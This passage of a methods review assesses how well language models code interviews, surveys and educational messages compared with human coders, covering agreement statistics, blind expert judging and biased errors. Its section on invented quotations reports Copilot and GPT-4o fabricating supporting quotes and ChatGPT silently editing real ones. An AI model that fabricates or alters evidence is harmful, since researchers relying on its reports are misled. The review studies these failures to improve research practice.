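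Later models seem to have the same tendency to code literally. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compares a researcher's codes with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data were interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. One student worried that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as concern over ableism and other biases, while Claude coded it as concern about AI bias and discrimination. Claude's code is accurate but leaves out ableism, the most important word in a study of disabled students.

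The criticism that Claude only paraphrases is less convincing in some other cases. One student liked the robot's encouraging manner, which soothed anxiety and broke the options down. The researcher's code was "Breaks it down", and Claude's was "Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety". Markelius and colleagues fault Claude for picking out one prominent detail, but the human code does the same and is nearly a quotation. They discuss only six passages, which they chose because the two codes were unusually similar or different. One of the researchers did all the rating.

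Better evidence that models code literally comes from researchers who corrected the codes as they worked. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), researchers studying education in Ghana repeatedly rewrote neutral AI codes to bring out the strain that teachers and institutions were under. Codes that used the participants' own words needed the least revision. This suggests dividing the work so that the model collects telling phrases and the researcher decides what they imply.

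More elaborate systems may narrow the gap. *Automated Health Care Thematic Analysis Using a Multiagent Large Language Model* describes a system called CoTI, in which one part refines the instructions and another uses them to code. The refined instructions required direct quotes, full context and a clear chain of reasons for each code. On 12 transcripts, CoTI produced a codebook similar to the senior investigators' own. But the similarity measure compared the codes' wording and general meaning, so "discrimination" would score as fairly similar to "ableism".

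### Grouping codes into themes

In *Comparing GPT-4 and Human Researchers in Health Care Data Analysis* (Li, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 analysed interviews with 20 men who had adult-acquired buried penis, a urological condition that often causes great distress. GPT-4 processed each interview separately. A reviewer who hadn't seen the earlier human analysis then grouped its output into themes.

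| Theme | Interviews, human researchers | Interviews, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary issues | 19 | 15 |
| Sexual issues | 19 | 16 |
| Mental health | 11 | 11 |
| Effects on social life | 16 | 15 |
| Hygiene | 14 | 13 |
| Contributing factors | 20 | 0 |

The totals look close for the first five themes, but the two analyses often disagreed about which men had each problem (kappa = 0.40). This kappa covers only those five themes in 20 interviews, or 100 decisions, and leaves out the theme that GPT-4's analysis missed completely. Including that theme adds 20 disagreements and lowers kappa to about 0.20.

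That missing theme covered what had made the condition worse, such as weight gain or repeated surgery. When the team ran one interview through GPT-4 ten times, it produced a code for weight challenges in eight of the runs. The material may therefore have been in GPT-4's output, but the reviewer who built the themes may have had no reason to group it under causes. The study tests the reviewer's use of that output at least as much as it tests GPT-4.

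GPT-4 also found less detail within themes. The human researchers recorded pain during sex or masturbation in seven interviews and GPT-4 in none. They recorded depression in ten, while GPT-4 found it in six according to the paper's table and four according to its abstract. GPT-4's inconsistency between runs helps to explain this. In ten repeated runs, it found body image and chronic pain every time and depression nine times, but anxiety and social isolation only once each. A single run is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether a patient mentioned something in passing.

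Some of GPT-4's extra findings were good and others weren't. It identified strain on a marriage in an interview where the human researchers had recorded no effect on social life. In another interview, it reported social withdrawal and quoted a patient who hated the thought of others believing "there is nothing that can be done". But the patient was speaking up for other people with the condition, which is almost the opposite of withdrawing.

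With GPT-5, themes were closer to the human standard. Hill and colleagues had the same analysts and systems create themes from the focus group, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each analysis captured 14 ideas the panel had found. The two people averaged 3.64 and 4.07, ChatGPT-5 4.07, QualiGPT 3.93 and Claude 3.64. Only ChatGPT-5 passed the test for scoring no more than half a point below the people. QualiGPT scored above the human average of 3.86 but failed the test because its ratings varied too much for 14 of them to rule out a deficit that large. QualiGPT got a 1 for the harm done by generic advice, and Claude got a 1 for fragmented care. The paper describes blinding for the analysts but not for whoever gave the ratings.

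All three systems captured the need for flexible programmes from a participant's question about fluctuating conditions, "can it change like that?" They scored 5 on this idea, while both human analysts scored 3. Hill and colleagues thought the human analysts saw more in what participants said about feeling connected, but the ratings for peer support don't reflect this. Human analyst 1 scored 3 and ChatGPT-5 scored 4.

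*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu et al., 2026) compared the codes and themes that GPT-5.4 and human coders created for 903 survey answers from doctoral students. It measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which checks for every pair of answers whether both coders put the pair in the same group. The index is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but agreement on codes ranged from 0.35 for a question about money to 0.85 for a final "anything else" question.

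Bergmann and colleagues consider this close to human consistency, which they put at 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with that person's own themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

In another comparison, *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model gave each segment more codes than the human annotator did, 2.33 against 1.85 on average, but grouped them into fewer, larger themes. Broad themes are more likely to overlap with a human analysis, since almost anything patients say will fit under "mental health", but they also make it easier to miss finer distinctions between people's experiences.

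### Invented quotations

Early tools sometimes invented the evidence for their themes. In September 2024, Jowsey and colleagues gave Copilot five published health datasets to analyze. On average, 58 percent of the quotes in each analysis had no source in the data, although one analysis had no invented quotes. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages of a dataset, even when it ran to more than 150.

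One invented quote began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue", which reads more like a summary than interview speech. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for codes, themes, participant numbers and quotes in a single 800-word report. Splitting the work into smaller steps, as De Paoli did, seems to help but doesn't rule out invented quotes. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* includes a study in which GPT-4o reproduced the main themes that human analysts had found, but reviewers found fabricated quotes.

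Jowsey and colleagues checked the human researchers' quotes as well and couldn't find an average of about 15 percent of them in the source data. Most of the missing quotes may be genuine, since one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews. But another team's paper contained quotes that weren't in its full dataset, and that team didn't reply when asked about them.

A subtler problem is that the model can edit a real quote without saying so. In *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections* (Wachinger, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT suggested quotes that suited its themes but didn't always indicate where it had edited them. It had named the themes first and supplied codes and quotes only on request, and the researchers suspected that it had fitted the evidence to the themes afterwards. If so, even accurate quotes would show only that a theme is possible, not how many participants had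 said something different.

Outright invention was rare in the newer systems that Hill and colleagues tested. They checked all 168 passages that the three systems gave as evidence and found that two, both from QualiGPT, did not support the code and another five supported it only partly. The systems more often coded the facilitators' words as if participants had said them. This happened 14 times, even though the transcript labelled the speakers and the instructions ruled it out. The facilitators had just presented their own proposal to the focus group, so their enthusiasm for the tool could be reported as the patients' opinion.

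A short program can catch both problems by searching the transcript for every quote and rejecting any that are missing or come from a facilitator. Jennings and colleagues deleted the facilitator's lines, but a participant's "yes, exactly" may lose its meaning without them. Keeping the lines as context but rejecting them as evidence avoids this. Such a program would not have caught GPT-4's mistake about the patient who spoke up for others, because that quote was real.

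### When a different set of themes is an error

Some differences between a model's themes and a researcher's are plainly mistakes. Inventing a quote is wrong under any method, and so is basing a report about 150 pages of data on only the first three. Reading a call to help other patients as social withdrawal is wrong under any method that aims to identify what the speaker meant.

Leaving out a theme is harder to judge. A surgeon who wants to advise patients needs to know that weight gain made the condition worse, so an analysis that omits contributing factors fails for that purpose. A researcher studying shame might not need them. Li, Fernandez and colleagues gave GPT-4 general prompts, and a prompt that asked about causes might well have produced the theme. Researchers can call an omission an error only if the prompt stated what the analysis was for.

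In the study of disabled students, the researcher's themes and Claude's overlapped only weakly, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. The researcher's five themes were about how an interaction felt: whether it flowed, how much effort it took, whether it showed sensitivity to disability, who had the power and whether it was socially satisfying. Claude's were about comparing the devices, feeling safe, the robot's physical presence, risks and practical value. Both are sensible ways to sort the same remarks, and an engineer might prefer Claude's. Reflexive researchers wouldn't treat the 0.23 as a measure of quality.

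But Claude's version scattered the remarks about power across three themes, so a reader would probably miss that control was a concern for these students. Hill and colleagues saw something similar when participants complained about impersonal care. The human analysts wrote codes such as "patients as individuals", while the systems treated the complaint as a fault in service design. Neither is a misreading, but if models regularly produce the practical account, a field that relies on them will keep producing findings about services and devices and fewer about how people felt they were treated.

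Running the model again may not help if it consistently prefers certain readings. Repetition would probably have recovered the anxiety that GPT-4 reported in only one run out of ten, because the model sometimes detected it. But when four models coded the same material twice for *Agreement Is Not Quality*, their labels hardly changed, so their disagreements with people were not random slips. A second human analyst with a different background is more likely than a repeat run to group the remarks about power together.

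## Whether human coding is the right standard

The scores in the 2-Sigma study count some of GPT-4o's codes for excitement as mistakes, even though the human coders agreed on rereading that those passages did sound excited. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow both answers. Comparing the model's codes with human labels doesn't show which of these is the case.

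Raw agreement, kappa and Jaccard similarity all stay the same if you swap the two coders. So does F1, because the swap only exchanges precision and recall. In the earlier example with 8 disagreements in 100 passages, kappa would be 0.56 whether the model got all 8 wrong, the person did, or all 8 could reasonably go either way.

When a model and a human annotator disagree, someone has to reread the text to find out which of them is wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 31 GPT-4o answers that had been counted as errors. In 13 of them, or 42 percent, the human annotator had made the mistake. Most of the others were GPT-4o's errors. For o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, 10 of 35 apparent errors were the annotator's. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not catch mistakes that the annotator and the model shared.

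In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 human annotations in the same way as the models', on tasks such as marking contradictions in computer-written text and spotting propaganda techniques. They judged only 45.3 percent of the human annotations correct, about the same share as for the models. The model annotations they judged correct had only 24 percent overlap with the human ones, so scoring the models against the human annotations would have penalised many correct answers.

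Reviews like these can be biased if the reviewer knows which label came from a person. The reviewer may trust that label more, or may be looking for proof that the model was right.

### A blind test on teachers' messages

*Agreement Is Not Quality* dealt with this by hiding the source. Its data were 2,560 messages from conversations that schoolteachers and other educators had with an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes for what the educators were using the platform for, such as grading or planning a unit, and a message received about two codes on average.

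Three researchers with backgrounds in education wrote the definitions, went through three rounds of practice coding and discussion, and then coded separately. Five models received the same definitions and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

On about 285 messages that all three people coded, Jaccard similarity averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model. The people had talked through borderline cases together, which would raise their agreement with one another whether or not it made their coding better. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models were much worse, though most evaluations would conclude that it does.

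The team then brought in an expert with a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding. The expert saw a message with two sets of codes, without knowing who or what had produced either, and could prefer one set, accept both or reject both. Of the 855 comparisons, 555 paired a person with a model, 210 paired two models, 85 paired two people, and five covered rare codes.

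The expert picked a winner in 515 of the 555 pairs of human and model coding. The expert preferred the human coding in 265 of those 515 pairs, or 51.5 percent (95 percent interval, 47 to 56 percent), and the model coding in the other 250. A strong overall preference for human coding is therefore very unlikely, though a slight one is possible.

The individual models did very differently:

| Model | Jaccard with people | Human codes the model also gave | Model's codes the human also gave | Blind pairs won against people | p-value |
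|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 58.8% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 47.0% | 47.1% | 57.8% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 48.4% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 27.0% | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.048 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 42.0% | 40.3% | 37.3% | 0.013 |

The team tested whether each model did better or worse than an even split with people, but didn't correct the p-values for running five tests. The simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which leaves none of the five results significant. There is stronger evidence that the models differ from each other. A single chi-squared test comparing the five win rates, based on the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.003.

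The near tie between people and models therefore depends heavily on which models the team chose. Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, the remaining models would have won 55 percent of their pairs. Five models like GPT-4o would have won about 40 percent, and the team would have concluded that the expert preferred people.

The table also complicates the paper's argument that agreement is a poor guide to quality. The two models with the lowest Jaccard similarity to people also lost most often in the blind test. Agreement scores greatly exaggerated the gap between people and the best models, but they would have helped a team avoid the two weakest ones.

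### Why GPT-4o did badly

GPT-4o left 40.7 percent of the messages uncoded, compared with 2.2 percent for the human coders. About half of the codes it did apply matched a human coder's, the highest rate of the five models. Its main fault may therefore have been failing to apply codes rather than applying the wrong ones.

If empty sets were as common in GPT-4o's blind pairs as in its coding overall, and the expert always preferred the human's codes to an empty set, GPT-4o won about two-thirds of its remaining pairs. Both assumptions are guesses, but this rough calculation shows that a win rate of 39.8 percent is compatible with quite good judgment on the messages GPT-4o actually coded.

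In the 2-Sigma study, GPT-4o had the opposite problem and applied codes more often than people did. It judged one code at a time in that study, whereas here it had to pick from 72 at once. The two studies differ in many other ways, but Dunivin also got lower agreement from GPT-4 when one prompt contained the whole codebook. A team that sees many uncoded passages could try splitting the codebook across several prompts before giving up on the model.

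### Putting people and models on one scale

Win rates against people leave out the pairs in which two models or two people met. They also treat a win over a strong coder like a win over a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons, uses all the results together. It gives each coder a score, written $\beta$, and assumes that coder $i$ beats coder $j$ with probability

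$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Only the difference between two coders' scores matters. If their scores are equal, each should win half the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the expert's 801 clear choices most likely.

Claude Opus had the highest score, +0.351, and GPT-4o the lowest, −0.524. The difference is 0.875, so Opus should win

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.875}} \approx 0.71$$

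or about 71 percent of direct comparisons. The best human coder scored +0.288, just 0.063 below Opus. Opus should win 52 percent of its comparisons with that person, which is practically a tie, while the same person should beat GPT-4o about 69 percent of the time.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above the other two people, and Claude Haiku ranked below all three. GPT-4o was the only model whose 95 percent interval didn't overlap with any person's. Haiku won slightly fewer of its pairs against people than GPT-4o did, but the Bradley–Terry scores also include comparisons between models, and GPT-4o presumably did worse in those.

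Giving each coder a single score treats the better coder as better on everything. This simplification is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't describe well how the expert judged individual codes.

### Codes the expert gave to people, and codes the expert gave to models

The team compared codes by looking at cases where only one of the two sets contained a given code and counting how often the expert endorsed it. A high percentage means the expert usually agreed with whoever had applied the code.

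| Code | Endorsed when a person applied it | Endorsed when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 71% | 35% |
| Special Education (IEP) | 64% | 64% |
| Research and Source Analysis | 33% | 62% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 32% | 56% |
| ELA Skills Development | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |

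The codes at the top depend on a purpose that the teacher may not state. For example, a quiz could be meant for a final grade (a summative assessment) or to check progress during a unit. To apply Tiered Scaffolding, the coder has to recognize that the teacher wants different levels of support for different students. Models tended to apply these codes too freely.

On Inquiry and Deep Questions, the models often applied the code where the human coders hadn't, and the expert usually agreed with the models. The team suggests that the human coders may have missed relevant content because they were tired, cautious or unaware of it. Such omissions are likely when people code thousands of messages with 72 possible labels.

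The human coders agreed with one another fairly well on ELA Skills Development, which covers English language arts, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.48. Such agreement is normally a reason to trust coders, but the expert endorsed the models' use of the code twice as often as theirs. The team concludes that the coders shared a habit of applying the code too narrowly.

Another possible explanation is that the coders deliberately settled on a narrow meaning, since they wrote the definitions and then spent three rounds working out how to use them. Neither the expert nor the models were part of those discussions. An outsider who takes a definition at face value will probably side with a model that does the same. In that case, the definition is at fault because it doesn't say what the team meant, and the human labels may still be the right ones for the project.

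The percentages are also less precise than they look. The expert chose between whole sets, so a code could gain credit because another code in the same set was good. The median number of contested pairs per code was only 18. If a code had nine from each side and the expert had no real preference, a gap of 44 points or more would appear about one time in ten. With over 70 codes, about seven gaps of that size could be chance. The team sorted 15 codes into a group that requires people and 12 into a group better left to models. These groups probably reflect real differences on the whole, but a decision about a particular code would require more comparisons.

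### What one expert's preference can establish

The blind test's results depend on one expert's judgment. The team acknowledges that another expert might have sided with the human coders more often, and that a panel would have been better. With a single judge, nobody can tell how much the results reflect a widely shared view of good coding rather than one person's taste.

An inconsistent judge would also produce something close to a tie. If the expert had picked at random in half the pairs, a real preference of 53 percent for people would appear as 51.5 percent, and a real preference for one model would shrink in the same way. The clear spread between models shows that the expert wasn't choosing entirely at random, but not how consistent the choices were. Showing the expert some pairs twice would have been an easy way to check.

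Blind judges can also be swayed by length. In *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues, 2026), people and ChatGPT 4.0 each described what was new in research projects on opioid overdose. Human raters who couldn't see the source gave ChatGPT's descriptions an average of 4.47 out of 5 for depth and detail, and the human ones 3.33. Longer descriptions tended to score higher (correlation 0.34). The raters had also written the human descriptions, and they may have recognised either source's style despite the blinding.

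The teachers' messages were a better test in this respect, because every coder picked from the same list, so writing style could not reveal which codes came from a model. But the three strongest models assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, while people assigned 1.52. If the expert preferred fuller sets of codes, that could explain some of the models' success. It can't explain all of the results, because Claude Haiku lost most often and did not assign notably few codes.

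### Texts that divide people and models alike

Nakamura and colleagues approached the problem without asking anyone to judge whether the model's or the person's coding was better. They reasoned that if models and people apply a codebook equally well, a model should agree with a person about as often as two people agree, and both should have trouble with the same texts.

In one paper, the three authors took a yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech in parliament uses emotive language. For each question, they and 13 models coded the same 100 texts. Agreement among the authors ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive language, where two people gave the same answer only 53 percent of the time.

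| | Seven questions with higher human agreement | Seven questions with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, person with person | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha, person with model, leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

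Twelve of the 13 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The models were nearly unanimous on texts where all three people agreed. Their average disagreement was about three times as high on texts that divided the people, close to what an 11–2 vote would give.

On a yes-or-no question, any disagreement among three people is a two-to-one split, so the last row of the table shows how often the models sided with the majority when people disagreed. They did so about two times in three. If these texts were pure toss-ups, it should have been about half. Some of the lone human dissenters had probably made a mistake that most of the models avoided. Possibly, the models and the majority also both leaned towards whichever answer was more common.

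### Ambiguous or merely difficult

Nakamura and colleagues see the shared trouble spots as evidence that the texts or rules are ambiguous, but texts that are merely difficult can produce the same pattern. Nearly everyone makes more mistakes on long multiplications than on short ones, though each has exactly one right answer. Human coders disagreed somewhat more on longer texts, where a tired reader could easily miss something.

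Some of the contested texts do look ambiguous, though. In one speech, a member of parliament praises a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for a local hospital. This could be an appeal to emotion or the ordinary courtesy of the House of Commons, and a rule about "emotionally charged words" doesn't settle which. In another text, a few short sentences of notes, an adviser to an American president remarks that the rebels are "not all of the same stripe". Coders had to decide whether the passage was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters, but it touched on both.

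A better test is to change the coding rule and see whether the disagreement goes away. When the authors revised their codebook on an opponent's politics, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, but they had written the rules and had already seen the texts.

They also ran a cleaner version with workers hired online. They randomly gave 10 workers the old codebook and 12 the new one, and all 22 coded the same 20 texts. Disagreement among the workers, on an index from 0 to 0.5, was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The workers hadn't helped develop the new rules or seen the texts before, so the wording itself must have helped. Their agreement with the authors rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could be chance.

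This is good evidence that an unclear rule caused much of the disagreement on that question. But only one of the 14 comparisons included a codebook revision like this, so the share of disagreement that comes from ambiguity in the others is unknown.

### How far the equivalence reaches

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. This applies best to coders who, like the models, have only a codebook. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did themselves. Dunivin's two coders, who had developed their codebook together, averaged a kappa of 0.76 on the Du Bois passages. A model that matches coders who never conferred may still perform well below such a team.

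The authors checked whether they were unusually poor coders. For three of the studies, their labels differed from the original researchers' labels no more than they differed from one another. They also tried three more datasets with the original codebooks, including one with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. On that dataset, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the authors averaged 0.46. This makes it less likely that the main result depends on yes-or-no questions or on hastily written codebooks. But choosing one of 12 categories is much simpler than choosing any number of codes from a list of 72.

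None of the 13 models was a version of GPT-4. The proprietary models came out between October 2025 and April 2026, and several of the older open models were much smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be. The finding that models and people are equivalent therefore can't be applied to GPT-4o, whose only result in these two studies is last place in the blind ranking.

In the focus-group study by Hill and colleagues, the outside analysts and the AI systems both averaged a kappa of only 0.34 with the panel. The paper describes the panel's consensus as a practical reference rather than objective truth. When capable people and capable models show equally low agreement with a panel, the first thing to examine is what the panel knew that the codebook left out.

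### Using disagreement between models

If models tend to disagree on ambiguous texts, a team can use their disagreement to find those texts without having people read everything. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with five specialists with doctorates in political science. Two coded speeches about climate change, and three coded conditions the World Bank had attached to loans. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60 percent of the time on those where the models disagreed most, which is not far above chance for a yes-or-no question. The test used just 40 texts, all from these two extremes, so the signal will be weaker for texts in the middle.

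Finding a disputed text doesn't reveal how to code it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a codebook of 30 labels for what happens in tutoring sessions. Six models from six companies applied an early draft of the codebook, and the team collected the messages on which the models disagreed most. The team then revised the draft in several ways and measured how well models matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other messages.

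| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early draft | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model from the disputed messages alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model after experts answered questions about the disputes (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten by a model after experts labelled disputed messages and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts themselves over six months | 57.8% |

Showing a model the disputes without expert guidance did not improve its accuracy, because it had no information about which side of a boundary the experts would choose. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points when two experts each labelled 60 disputed messages and explained their choices, which took each expert about three hours.

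However, the three hours are not a fair substitute for the six months. The experts wrote their explanations after finishing the long project, so they could draw on what they had learned from it. They had also produced the labels used for scoring. None of the versions used explanations of randomly chosen messages, so the result doesn't show how much it helped to pick the disputed ones. He and colleagues scored every codebook by its match with the experts, so they show how to convey a team's reading to a model, not whether that reading is the best one.

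The many teams that use only one model could run it several times and look for labels that change, but this works only with some models. In ten runs by Nakamura and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41 percent of the texts that divided people and 11 percent of the others. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2 and 1 percent, so repeat runs would have flagged almost none of the texts.

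A model's stated confidence has similar limits. In the study of teachers' messages, people agreed with 64 percent of the codes that GPT-4o gave its highest confidence scores and 27 percent of those it gave its lowest. But GPT-4o never scored its confidence above 0.9. If a team had used 0.9 as the cutoff for human review, which would have been reasonable with Claude Opus, it would have had to review all of GPT-4o's codes.

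### When models agree and people don't

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, likewise found that models from different companies made some of the same confident mistakes on science and mathematics questions. These mistakes could be detected because the questions have known answers. Qualitative coding has no answer key, so a shared mistake would look the same as agreement on a clear text.

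*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a different paper from the similarly titled study of teachers' messages, may provide an example. Three models judged why school students were struggling in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed closely with one another (alpha 0.77), but their kappas with the human consensus on the same 100 items were only 0.52 to 0.60. The paper treats the difference as error that the models shared.

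The pattern was much the same for the teachers' messages. Jaccard similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.30 between models and people. When all five models gave a message the same code, people had also given it only 63 percent of the time. Of the codes that people applied, 32 percent were missed by all five models. Yet the blind expert chose the models' codes almost as often as the people's. A blind judge in the tutoring study might have found some of the models' shared "errors" to be reasonable readings, or might have confirmed that they were wrong.

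When a team uses several models, the texts on which they disagree are a good place to start reading. The team should also read a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, since any mistake they all share will be among those. Some texts will stay ambiguous under even the best codebook, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results for these instead of forcing a single label.

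### Standards from outside the coding

A blind expert's judgment is still a reader's opinion, and Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that education research should also check labels against something else. They describe a study in which trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake, and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. Because those questions had fixed answers, they offered a way to judge the marking of the written responses without assuming that the human markers were right.

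Human markers' scores correlated with the multiple-choice results at 0.42, GPT-4o's at 0.41, and those of LearnLM, a Google model for education, at 0.48. With 88 responses, differences this small aren't meaningful, so the test gives no reason to prefer the human marks to GPT-4o's. The test is also fairly imprecise, because all three correlations are moderate and a multiple-choice question can't measure everything in a written answer.

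Thomas and colleagues would also ask whether the labels help anyone learn. If a code for good tutoring questions is valid, students whose tutors ask more questions that receive that code should make more progress, other things being equal. A team could compare human and model labels by how well each set predicts that progress, even if they often disagree.

This works only when a code ought to predict something researchers can measure separately. In the anaemia survey, researchers could check "GP sees no serious illness" against medical records, and patients whose answers are coded as dismissal might be more likely to change doctors. It is much harder to think of an outcome that would show whether "I know my body" was the right reading of a patient's answer.

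## Whether coding errors distort a study's findings

A team that codes thousands of texts usually cares less about any single label than about a pattern, such as whether one group raises a subject more often than another. In the Du Bois study, Dunivin argued that noisy labels matter less for this purpose, because automated coding can make a sample many times larger and random mistakes tend to average out. Dunivin states that this holds only if the errors are confined to borderline cases and are not "otherwise systematically biased".

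Suppose a model codes interviews with two groups of 100 people for whether the speaker expresses an aspiration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews that express an aspiration | 30 | 30 |
| Interviews the model marks, all correctly | 30 | 15 |

Kappa over all 200 interviews is 0.81, which counts as almost perfect agreement. Yet the study would report a 15-percentage-point difference between two identical groups, with a p-value of about 0.01. Interviewing 1,000 people in each group would make the problem worse, because the model would count 300 cases in one group and 150 in the other, and the false difference would look practically certain.

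If the 15 misses had been spread evenly, the model would have found 22 or 23 aspirations in each group, and the study would correctly report no difference. Random misses can also shrink a real difference, say from 15 points to 11, but a large enough sample would still detect it. Calculating kappa for each group separately is a simple precaution. Here kappa is 1.00 for group A and 0.58 for group B, a difference that the pooled figure doesn't show.

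*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a proof by Ludwig and colleagues that even a model that is 95 percent accurate can bias later estimates if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. At that accuracy, errors can create a false difference of up to 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size. If one group supplies only a tenth of the texts and all the errors fall there in the same direction, the false difference is 50 points.

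Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a less extreme case, in which a researcher uses medical notes from 10,000 patients to test whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. The true effect in their statistical model was 1.0. A coder with 85 percent accuracy, whose errors were random, produced an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 94 percent accuracy, who mostly missed reactions among patients on the new drug, produced 0.37, which made the drug look safer than it was. Another coder with 94 percent accuracy, who mostly missed reactions in the comparison group, produced 1.43. Both of the more accurate coders produced estimates further from the true effect than the less accurate one did, though 1.43 was only slightly further.

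### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

The best-known evidence that this happens in real interviews is in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025). Interviewers asked Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and Bangladeshis living nearby about their hopes for their eldest child. The detailed figures here are from Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao's 2023 working paper, which used only models older or weaker than GPT-4.

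The 2,407 interviews were conducted in Bengali or Rohingya and then machine-translated into English. They averaged about 13 questions and answers, with 14 words per answer. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the paper uses 19 of their codes. Some of the codes make fine distinctions, such as between a parent's *ambition*, which is concrete (the child becoming a doctor), and *aspiration*, which is about values (the child living with dignity). Other codes cover what parents can do to help, including their budget, knowledge of the steps involved and reliance on God.

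The team tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Their prompts had most of the features that usually help: a full definition, four coded examples with reasons, a request for reasoning before the label, and only one code and one answer at a time. They compared these models with their own method, iQual, which trains a small separate model for each code on the sociologists' labels. They scored all the models on 200 interviews kept out of training.

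| Method | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85% |

All three language models applied most codes too often, to different degrees. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In GPT-3.5's coding, the ratio was about 3, so a report based on it would have made the parents seem much more secular.

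The team then checked whether they could predict a model's errors from facts about the speaker, such as refugee status, education, income, past trauma and the sex of the eldest child. They could for the language models on many of the codes, but for iQual on only one code in 19, which is about what chance would produce.

These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' labels, low educational ambitions were more common among refugees than among their neighbours. GPT-3.5's labels showed no reliable difference, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5's labels also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this. When the team used iQual to extend the coding to more interviews, the estimate for boys had the opposite sign from GPT-3.5's.

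Ashwin and colleagues use "bias" to mean that the models' errors were not random with respect to the speakers. They don't claim that the models were prejudiced against anyone. A model that applies a code whenever a subject comes up will make more errors on people who talk about that subject more, regardless of what it has learned about refugees.

The prompts may also have contributed. In the examples for the code "High Ability", which marks extraordinary efforts to secure a child's future, one parent saves up for a science summer camp and another works two jobs to pay for college. Neither looks much like the extraordinary efforts a parent might make in a refugee camp. The paper doesn't test other examples, so it is unclear how much these mattered.

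### The case for a small trained model

Ashwin and colleagues prefer iQual for more than its scores. A team needs a good set of human labels to find out whether a language model's errors are biased. It could use the same labels to train a small model, which would be trained only on data from the people in the study. In 2023, they called this "probably preferable" to using a language model. In the 2025 version, they wrote that it "may be preferable".

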